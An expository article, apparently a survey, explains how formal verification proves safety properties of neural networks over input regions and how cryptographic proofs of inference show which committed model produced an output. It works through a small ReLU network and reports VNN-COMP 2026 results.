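# Proving that a neural network's outputs are safe, and proving which model produced them

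## Four different statements that are called a proof about an AI output

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, an aircraft's sensor readings or encoded text, and computes an answer through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights from examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Engineers mostly judge such networks by testing them, but tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes a network's reading of a traffic light from red to green.

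Two lines of research offer proof of things that testing cannot establish. Formal verification, which computer scientists first developed for software and circuits, tries to prove that a network's outputs have a stated property. Cryptographic proof of inference ("inference" is the running of a finished network) tries to prove which model produced an output. A customer who pays to use a large model over the internet sees only the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that the provider may have run a smaller model, a copy with less precise numbers or only some of the layers, or may have sent back a stored answer to a similar question. All of these save the provider money, and if they happen on only a small share of requests, the customer cannot detect them from the text alone.

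Researchers in both fields speak of "verifying" an AI output, as do statisticians and mathematicians working on related problems. They can mean at least four things by it.

### One small network, four statements

We call the network f, its weights w, its input x and its output y = f(x). The network below is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

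- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The first layer comes from a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang. The six weights (multipliers) are 1 and 1 for h1, 1 and −1 for h2, and 1 and 1 for y. At the point (0.5, 0.25), h1 is 0.75, h2 is 0.25 and y is 1.0.

Suppose y sets the speed of a machine, and the machine must never go faster than 2.5. That requirement is a specification, meaning a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Four different statements about y can each be called a proof.

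1. A *proof over a region*: every input x in a region X gives an output that satisfies the specification. For the small network, y never exceeds 2.5 anywhere in the square.
2. A *check of one output*: this output satisfies the specification, whatever produced it. Here, 1.0 does not exceed 2.5.
3. A *statistical guarantee*: outputs violate the specification at most at a stated rate, with stated confidence. Here, with 99% confidence, y exceeds 2.5 on no more than 0.53% of points drawn at random from the square.
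4. A *proof of inference*: this output y equals f(x) for the weights that a commitment fixes. Here, the committed weights give 1.0 at (0.5, 0.25).

The proof over a region takes one line of algebra here, because the output y always equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of those can exceed 2 inside the square. Real networks allow no such shortcut, so people use verification tools, which are programs that compute limits on the network's values or search for an input that violates the property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the question in two equivalent forms, whether the property holds for every x in X and whether some x in X violates it. If no violating input exists, the property holds. If the specification had been "y never exceeds 1.5", a tool could have disproved it by finding the point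 (1, 0), where y is 2.

Researchers have studied local robustness most, which means that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Other specifications come from the network's task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Engineers can write this requirement as intervals on five sensor readings and a condition on the output.

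Checking a single output doesn't show that every output will be correct, but it avoids having to inspect the program that produced it. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses sorting as its example. The sorted list should be in order and contain exactly the same items as the original. Confirming the order is quick. Confirming that the items are the same is about as hard as sorting, unless the program also supplies a record of where each item came from, in which case one pass down the list is enough. Such a record is a certificate, meaning evidence for a property that somebody can check without repeating the work that produced it. The sorting program may be full of bugs, because only the short checking program has to be right, and the article reports a proof that its checker is. The article calls the method "selfish" because it covers only the runs that actually happen.

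In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof mechanically, so the reader need not care whether a professor or a machine found it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that the check is conclusive even if the proposer is "merely a lucky guesser". But the check covers only the formal statement, which can differ from the claim somebody had in mind. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists ways this can happen: a missing hypothesis, a badly encoded function, or a weakened conclusion. The formal statement may also cover only part of the claim. In December 2026 the AI company OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) noted that Lean had accepted a proof of one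 such sphere, while the papers assert that infinitely many exist. One sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture at issue, but it doesn't establish that there are infinitely many.

The gap between the formal statement and the intended one is much larger for a chatbot's reply. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of claim about an output. The first is that the output is correct about the outside world ("this diagnosis is correct"), which would need a formal model of that world to prove. The second is about the result of a stated computation on the output, such as whether a certain score is exactly 82.3%. The paper's certificates cover only the second kind.

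Statistical guarantees are useful when nobody can list every input or write the specification as a formula. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability p that a language model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many replies. The "oracle" that classifies replies as harmful can be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator. Computing p exactly would mean going through every possible reply, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The alternative is to draw n independent replies, count the harmful ones and apply a classical formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If none is harmful, p is at most 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. With n = 1,000 and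 α = 0.01, this bound is 0.53%, which is where the figure for the small network came from. The algebra shows that the true rate for that network is zero, but no finite number of draws can reduce the bound to zero.

The guarantee depends on the distribution the random draws come from. *Lumos* (2025) includes the prompts in the randomness. It draws them from a distribution, such as one of prompts that tend to elicit harm, and its guarantee holds for that distribution. The small network violates the stricter limit of 1.5 on 14% (exactly 9/64) of points drawn uniformly from the whole square, but on none drawn from the half where x1 is negative. Both figures are correct, so a violation rate is not very informative unless the distribution is reported with it.

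### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

If the provider published the weights, anyone with a large enough computer could rerun the model and compare the outputs, as *zkComposer* (2026) observes. Companies regard their weights as trade secrets, so a proof of inference uses two cryptographic tools to work without published weights.

The first is a commitment, a short string that the provider computes from the weights and some random digits and then publishes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires the commitment to be hiding, meaning that the string leaks nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the provider cannot feasibly open the same string to different weights later. Hiding depends on the random digits, because without them anyone could guess weights as simple as six small whole numbers, compute the string and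 check whether it matched.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the statement for inference as f(x) − y = 0, where the checker knows x and y but not the weights. The witness is the private information that makes the equation checkable. For the small network, the checker sees the commitment, the point (0.5, 0.25) and the output 1.0, and the witness consists of the six weights and the intermediate values 0.75 and 0.25. The output is public and still carries some information about the weights, so a customer who made enough queries could reconstruct a network this small from its outputs alone.

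Language models sample their tokens at random, so the output y depends on a random seed as well as on the weights and the prompt. *Sable* (2026) therefore defines the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, and r is a seed that the server did not choose. A server that could choose the seed could try different seeds until it got a reply it liked, then give a valid proof of that reply.

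### Two meanings of "sound"

Both fields call a good proof method "sound" and "complete", and they do not mean the same things.

In formal verification, "sound" and "complete" describe a tool. By the definitions in Kwiatkowska and Zhang, a tool is sound if a property holds whenever the tool returns "true". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and its "false" is always right. A tool that always returns "unknown" is therefore sound but useless. More commonly, a sound tool returns "unknown" for only some true properties. For example, a tool that bounds h1 and h2 separately gets at most 2 for each, and hence at most 4 for y, so it has to return "unknown" when asked whether y is at most 2.5, even though it is.

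In cryptography, completeness and soundness describe an exchange between a verifier and a prover who may be cheating. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness always succeeds. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. This guarantee usually assumes that the dishonest prover has limited computing power. Luck and colleagues use a stronger version, knowledge soundness, which requires that a successful prover hold a valid witness. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts the chance of a successful forgery at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model of 32 layers. That chance is too small to worry about, but the assumptions behind it deserve more attention: that a certain problem about discrete logarithms is hard, and that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or digital fingerprint. Wang notes that a large quantum computer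 would break the discrete-logarithm assumption.

Such assumptions can fail. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The findings do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether proofs like Wang's are exposed. A sound verification tool does not depend in this way on what an attacker can compute, though it can have bugs.

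Cryptographic soundness also covers only the statement as the programmers encoded it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) distinguishes whether the encoding captures the model that people care about from whether anyone can prove a false statement about the encoding. Soundness concerns only the second question. If a programmer had typed x1 + x2 twice and lost the minus sign, the proofs would still be cryptographically sound, but they would be about a different network.

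### Harmful outputs with a proof, good outputs without one

With the committed weights, the small network outputs 2.0 at (1, 0), which exceeds the stricter limit of 1.5. The provider can prove that the committed weights gave this output, and the checker will correctly accept the proof even though the output breaks the specification. Similarly, if a language model explains how to make a poison, the provider can supply a valid proof of inference for that explanation. Wang excludes attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool it, from what the system covers. Luck and colleagues show that even a model that an auditor has tested and approved can behave quite differently on new data while the commitment stays intact.

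A second network, g(x) = 2·ReLU(x1), illustrates the opposite case. It has one hidden unit, while f has two. Both networks give 1.0 at (0.5, 0.25), and they agree on exactly half of the square, wherever x1 is at least as large as x2 in absolute value. Like f, g never exceeds 2. If a provider secretly replaced f with the cheaper g, neither a check of the output 1.0 nor a proof over the region would expose the swap, because g gives the same output and the bound is as easy to prove for g as for f.

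A proof of inference would expose it at (0.25, 0.5), where f gives 0.75 and g gives 0.5, because no valid proof exists that f gives 0.5. It would not be exposed at (0.5, 0.25), because the statement "f gives 1.0 here" is true whichever network did the work, and the provider could run f afterwards to build the proof. *FlashProve-Next* states that its proof shows possession of a valid record of the computation, not which chip ran what, and that building the record later saves the provider nothing. The common name "proof of origin" is therefore slightly too generous, since the proof ties an output to a model's arithmetic but does not establish what happened in the data centre.

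Good outputs of unknown origin are no longer rare. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of proofs. Readers can check the Lean proofs without access to the model or evidence of which model produced them.

Statistical guarantees also don't settle whether a particular reply is safe. The reply on the screen could be one of the bad ones even if the failure rate is below 0.53%, and it could be fine even if the rate is high. The small network breaks the limit of 1.5 on 14% of the square, but its output of 1.0 is still within the limit. Among the statements, only the strongest implies a weaker one. If a property holds for every input in a region, its failure rate is zero for any distribution inside that region. Applying a proof about a region to a single output also requires showing that the output came from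 the same weights on an input inside the region, which is why some researchers want to join the two kinds of proof.

| Statement | Who must see the weights | Assumptions | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a region | Whoever runs the verification tool | The tool is sound, and the network it received matches the one in use | Behaviour outside the region; which network produced a given output |
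| Check of one output | Nobody | The checking program is correct | Every other output; where this one came from |
| Statistical guarantee | Nobody, if the examiner can draw samples | The draws are independent and come from the stated distribution; the judge of violations is reliable | Whether a given output is a violation; rates under other distributions |
| Proof of inference | Only the prover | The cryptographic problems are hard; the encoding matches the advertised model | Whether the output is true, safe or useful |

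Cordeiro and colleagues explain that current tools for proving a statement over a region take the network as a file in a standard format. The tool therefore analyses a translation of the network, which can give different results from the original, for example because it rounds numbers differently. The owner of a secret model must also either run the tool in-house and ask others to trust the result, or give the file to an outsider. Publishing the weights removes this secrecy problem. It also simplifies the proof of inference, because the prover can then drop the zero-knowledge property and the commitment, as Luck and colleagues note. Customers may still want the proof of inference, because checking it can take far less computing than running the model again.

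## Proving a property for every input: how the methods work

One reason to prove a property over a whole region of inputs is that tests leave some inputs out. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that some of these untested inputs may turn up often once the network is in use.

Testing usually covers only a tiny fraction of a network's possible inputs. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network would still recognise a handwritten 8 if someone brightened its 84 brightest pixels, each by a different amount. With brightness stored as 64-bit numbers, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ such pictures. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) raised the same concern about the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but sensor readings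 vary continuously, so no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory in an untested encounter.

Testing falls even further short of proof when someone is attacking the network. Suppose the small network's limit were 1.999. About one point in 4,000 of the square breaks it, so 1,000 random tests would have a 78% chance of all passing. But an attacker can find a violation just by raising x1 as far as it will go. A proof covers every input in the region, so as long as the attacker stays inside it, nobody has to guess which inputs they will try.

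### From a bound of 4 to a bound of 2

The goal is again to prove that y never exceeds 2.5 on the square. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs to the two ReLUs, so that h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2) and y = h1 + h2.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bounds, which calculates a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, which leads to the limit of 4 for y mentioned earlier. That limit is too high because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so no input does both. The method misses this because it doesn't track which inputs produced which values.

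A linear relaxation keeps that record. It replaces each ReLU by a straight line that lies on or above it. On the interval from −2 to 2, the lowest such line is (z + 2)/2, which touches the ReLU at both ends. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which the intervals did not capture, but 3 is still more than 2.5. At (1, 0) each line has the value 1.5, while each ReLU is only 1. No other straight lines do better over the whole square, because (z + 2)/2 is already the lowest line available.

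The way out is to split the square according to the signs of z1 and z2, because a ReLU whose input has a known sign is itself a straight line. Three cases are enough:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

Every point of the square falls under at least one case, so y never exceeds 2, and the claim holds with room to spare.

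Modern tools do much the same on networks with thousands or millions of neurons. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes their algorithms as combinations of three techniques: pushing a set of inputs through the network, encoding the question for a solver, and splitting the problem into smaller ones.

### Pushing a shape through the layers

Gehr and colleagues borrowed their method, abstract interpretation, from the analysis of ordinary programs. The analyser takes a geometric shape that contains every input in the region, rather than a single input. After each layer, it computes a new shape that contains every value the layer could produce. The method is sound because the property holds if the last shape lies within the allowed outputs. It is incomplete because the result is "unknown" if any part of the shape lies outside them, even though the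 network may never produce an output in that part.

How often the answer is "unknown" depends on the shape used. Boxes, which amount to interval bounds, are the fastest and loosest. General polyhedra are tight but slow. Gehr and colleagues give an example in which they enclose the same four points in the plane with each shape. The box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven, and the polyhedron five.

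A zonotope is a symmetric shape that a centre and a list of error terms describe, where each error term ranges freely from −1 to 1. In the small network the inputs are just x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. The linear step is exact: z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. At the ReLUs an approximation comes in. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so a new error term for each neuron can cover the gap:

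- h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2
- h2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + ε4/2

The sum is y = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The linear relaxation gave the same upper limit.

Only an "unstable" neuron, one whose input can be either positive or negative, needs a new error term. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same network on the quarter of the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. There z1 cannot be negative, so h1 = z1 exactly and only h2 needs approximating. The paper gets an upper limit of 3, while the true maximum is 2. Its error term for h2 is twice as wide as it has to be, and the narrowest one would give a limit of 2.5.

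The AI2 tool handled a ReLU more crudely, cutting the zonotope at zero, applying the ReLU to each half, and fitting a single zonotope around both results. It could also keep several pieces instead of one, which gave tighter results but took more computation. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) replaced AI2's method with approximations designed specifically for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and other functions that networks use. Even with its cruder method, AI2 was fast for its time. It settled questions within minutes on networks of 1,200 neurons or more, where the solver Reluplex took hours, and it could analyse an image network with 53,000 neurons.

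### Working backwards from the output

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which turns the linear relaxation into a general procedure. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs are left. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) sets the procedure out as two alternating steps. At every stage, y ≤ A·v + d, where A is a row of coefficients, d is a constant and v is the vector of values at the current layer.

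1. *Through a ReLU layer.* Each ReLU lies below an upper line aU·z + bU and above a lower line aL·z + bL. Where a coefficient in A is positive, the upper line takes the ReLU's place. Where it is negative, the lower line does, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. With A⁺ for the positive entries of A and A⁻ for the negative ones, the update is d ← d + A⁺bU + A⁻bL and A ← A⁺diag(aU) + A⁻diag(aL). Here diag(a) is the matrix with the entries of a on its diagonal, so each coefficient is simply multiplied by its own neuron's slope.
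2. *Through a linear layer.* Since z = W·h + b, where W holds the layer's weights and b its constants, the update is d ← d + A·b and A ← A·W.

The bound y ≤ A·x + d, written in terms of the input x, holds over the whole region. If each coordinate of x may differ from that of a centre x0 by up to ε, the largest value of the right-hand side is A·x0 + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in A.

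In the small network the procedure starts from A = (1, 1) and d = 0. The upper lines have slope 1/2 and constant 1, so the ReLU step gives A = (1/2, 1/2) and d = 2. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives A = (1, 0), and d stays at 2. The centre is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so the bound is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, as before.

To prove local robustness, CROWN applies the same calculation to differences between scores. If the current label is "cat", it bounds the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". If that difference stays below zero over the region, and the same holds for every other label, the decision cannot change. Repeating this for larger and smaller ε finds the largest distance that CROWN can certify. This is a lower bound on the true distance, because the network may well be robust further out.

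The lines for a neuron depend on the lowest value l and the highest value u that its input can take. CROWN therefore has to bound the layers in order, with a backward pass for each. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. CROWN is sound but, like every method that stops after a single relaxation, incomplete.

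An unstable neuron has one best upper line, but any lower line a·z with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise, because that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU. But the least area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the machine must also never run backwards, meaning y must not be negative. With l = −2 and u = 2, the rule gives slope 1 for both neurons, so y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Using slope 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which proves the requirement.

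*Fast and Complete* (2020) finds good slopes by taking gradient steps, the same method used to train networks. This version is called α-CROWN, where α stands for the adjustable slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the result will still be sound. The search cannot help with the claim y ≤ 2.5, because that calculation uses only upper lines.

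### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, branch and bound splits the problem into parts and computes bounds for each one. It discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading tools, reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

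One option is to split the input region. Splitting the small network's square into quarters is just enough to prove the claim, because CROWN's upper lines then give at most 2.5 on the two quarters where x1 is positive and at most 1 on the other two. Splitting works well for controllers with few inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network with its five sensor readings. It scales badly with the number of inputs, since halving each pixel's range in a 28-by-28 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

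Cutting up the input also has trouble with claims that are only just true. The small network satisfies y ≤ 2, but these lines can't prove it, no matter how many cuts we make along the axes. Any box that contains the corner (1, 1), however small, also contains points on both sides of the line where z2 = 0, and the relaxation on that box always gives an upper bound slightly above 2.

The other option is to split on neurons, as in the three cases above. A tool would first split on z1. With z1 ≤ 0 the bound is 2, so that branch is finished. With z1 ≥ 0 the bound is still 3, because the tool still uses the straight-line bound for h2. It then splits that branch on z2 and gets a bound of 2 in both halves.

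Branch and bound that splits on neurons can be incomplete, even after trying every case, if it ignores the constraints that define each case. Suppose both neurons are active, meaning that their inputs z1 and z2 are not negative. Then y = 2·x1. Since z1 + z2 is also 2·x1, x1 cannot be negative in this case, and neither can y. But a tool that substitutes back to the inputs and then minimises over the whole square includes points where x1 is negative. It reports a minimum of −2 and has no neuron left to split, so it cannot prove that y is never negative.

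A linear programming solver, which optimises a linear expression under linear conditions, can take the signs of z1 and z2 into account, but calling one for every case is slow. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a cheaper way. For any β1 and β2 that are not negative, the case satisfies

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2,

because the right-hand side only subtracts numbers that are zero or more. With β1 = β2 = 1 the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, and that is the correct minimum. The computer tunes the β values by gradient steps, just as it tunes the slopes. Branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster this way than with a linear programming solver.

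Together, these pieces make up the tool α,β-CROWN. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the tool tries the optimised bounds first and splits only if they fail. A later addition derives extra conditions, such as "these two neurons cannot both be active", from cases the search has already settled, and uses them to tighten the bounds everywhere else. Splitting on neurons eventually settles every question about a ReLU network, but with N unstable neurons it can require checking up to 2ᴺ cases.

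### Handing the question to a solver

The methods so far compute bounds, which may be too loose to prove the property. Katz and colleagues instead use a solver to search for a violation. For the small network, a violation is a point in the square where y ≥ 2.5.

Their program, Reluplex, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The conditions here are linear equations, apart from the ReLUs. An ordinary solver has to treat each ReLU as either active or inactive, and in the worst case it tries every combination. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The main idea of Reluplex, as Albarghouthi explains in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is to put off these choices for as long as possible.

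Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It gives every neuron two variables, one for the value going in (z) and one for the value coming out (h), and lets them disagree for a while. It then repairs one disagreement at a time. On the small network a search might go like this:

1. To reach y = 2.5, set h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5.
2. For h1 to be 2, z1 has to be 2, which means the point (1, 1). But there z2 is 0, so h2 should be 0 as well.
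3. Moving to (1, 0.5) makes z2 equal to 0.5 and repairs h2. Now z1 is 1.5, so h1 is wrong.
4. Lowering h1 to 1.5 means raising h2 to 1 to keep the sum at 2.5, and now h2 is wrong again.

The repairs never reach a solution, because none exists. After repairing a neuron a set number of times (five in the experiments), Reluplex splits on it. The search then reaches the three cases listed earlier, and the conditions in each contradict y ≥ 2.5. When a violation does exist, the repairs may find it without any split, as in Katz and colleagues' worked example.

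*Reluplex* proves that its procedure is sound and complete, though the program used floating-point arithmetic, which weakens the guarantee of soundness. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix the state of all the others. Even so, proving one property on 41 of the networks took 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and the program ran out of time on four more. Researchers continue to extend the method, for example to image networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

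Mixed-integer programming puts the same question to a general-purpose optimiser. Each neuron gets a switch t, which must be 0 or 1, and an extra variable s. In the small network the conditions for one neuron are

h − s = z, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ 2(1 − t), s ≤ 2t.

If t = 0, then s must be 0 and h = z, so the neuron is active. If t = 1, then h must be 0 and z cannot be positive, so the neuron is inactive. The 2s are the limits on z from the interval bounds. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the encoding needs such limits for every neuron, and that they are only guaranteed to exist if the input region is bounded.

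The optimiser begins by letting each t take any value between 0 and 1. Combining the conditions then gives h ≤ (z + 2)/2, the same line as in the linear relaxation. So mixed-integer programming also starts from a bound of 3 on the small network and has to split to get down to 2. The starting bound depends heavily on how tight the limits are. With 1,000 in place of 2, the line would be (z + 1,000)/2 and the bound would be useless.

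In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues gave eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks to several solvers, with four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. It apparently ran out of time whenever it had to split a question into cases. The encoding probably put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because it used a "very large" constant where tight limits would have helped. Today's tools combine the two approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with limits that its own bound propagation has already tightened.

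| Method | Result on the small network | Sound and complete? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≤ 4 | Sound, incomplete | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | y ≤ 3 | Sound, incomplete | Polynomial; one more error term per unstable neuron |
| CROWN | y ≤ 3 | Sound, incomplete | Grows as m²n³; optimising the slopes repeats the passes |
| Branch and bound on neurons | y ≤ 2 | Sound; complete if the bounds respect the splits | Up to 2ᴺ cases |
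| Reluplex | No point with y ≥ 2.5 | Sound and complete | Exponential in the worst case |
| Mixed-integer programming | y ≤ 2 | Sound and complete, given valid limits for each neuron | Exponential in the worst case |

### Why no method is fast on every network

Every complete method in the table can take exponential time, and this is probably unavoidable. In an appendix, Katz and colleagues show that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

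The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a few neurons can calculate each part:

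- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 is 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 0 if all three are 0. Otherwise it is exactly 1, however many of them are 1.
- "And" is the sum of the clauses. With three clauses, the output y is 3 only if all of them are true.

Any violation of the safety claim "y never reaches 3" is an assignment that satisfies the formula, so the claim is true exactly when no such assignment exists. A fast, complete verification tool would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

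The reduction still has a problem because a network's inputs can be fractions. If every input is 1/2, then every term is 1/2, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause comes out as 1, even if no assignment satisfies the formula. The reduction therefore needs an extra part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues proposed one, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it fails because it accepts every number between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 and requires the result to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

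Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the short evidence, without showing that some violating input can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are active. Given that list, checking whether a violating input exists is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. A network with a small, fixed number of ReLUs is therefore easy to verify, however many inputs it has. But the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when every weight and constant must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

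Proving safety, the reverse of finding a violation, means showing that none exists. This problem is therefore complete for coNP, the class in which every "no" has short evidence. The point (1, 0) alone refutes "y never exceeds 1.5", and anyone can check it with one run. Proving that y never exceeds 2.5 took a list of cases, and for a large network that list can become extremely long. If every true safety claim had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. A safety certificate can therefore be too long to store or send, even if someone finds it.

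The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, including ones built to encode a logic puzzle, so a particular trained network need not be hard to verify. CROWN can run in polynomial time without contradicting the theorem because it can return "unknown".

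## What has been proved about networks over all inputs

The best evidence on how hard trained networks are to verify in practice comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verification tools on a shared set of problems. In 2026 the winning tool settled 94% of the problems in the main track. These problems range from aircraft advisories to everyday photographs, and a proof means much more for some than for others.

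### VNN-COMP 2026

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as one image classifier with a hundred test images. Research groups propose benchmarks, and one enters the main track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding a violation, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

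The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so a perfect score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344. Of 3,373 problems, it proved the property in 1,982 and found a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and settled 3,108 problems. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT followed with 1,813.6 points and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

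A deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much the advanced methods add. It looks for violations with a standard attack, then tries CROWN with and without optimised slopes, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on nine of the benchmarks.

| Property | Network | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
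|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories obey stated rules | ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimated life of an aircraft part behaves sensibly | Collins Aerospace networks | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Predicted power-grid settings respect physical limits | Power-flow networks | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Label stays the same | CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Label stays the same | Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
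| Label stays the same | VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected object stays detected | Reduced YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety certificate holds in every state | Control-task certificates | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller is stable | Drone controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Seven image benchmarks account for 205 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The participants choose the benchmarks, and some proposers removed problems that were too easy, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for networks in general. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

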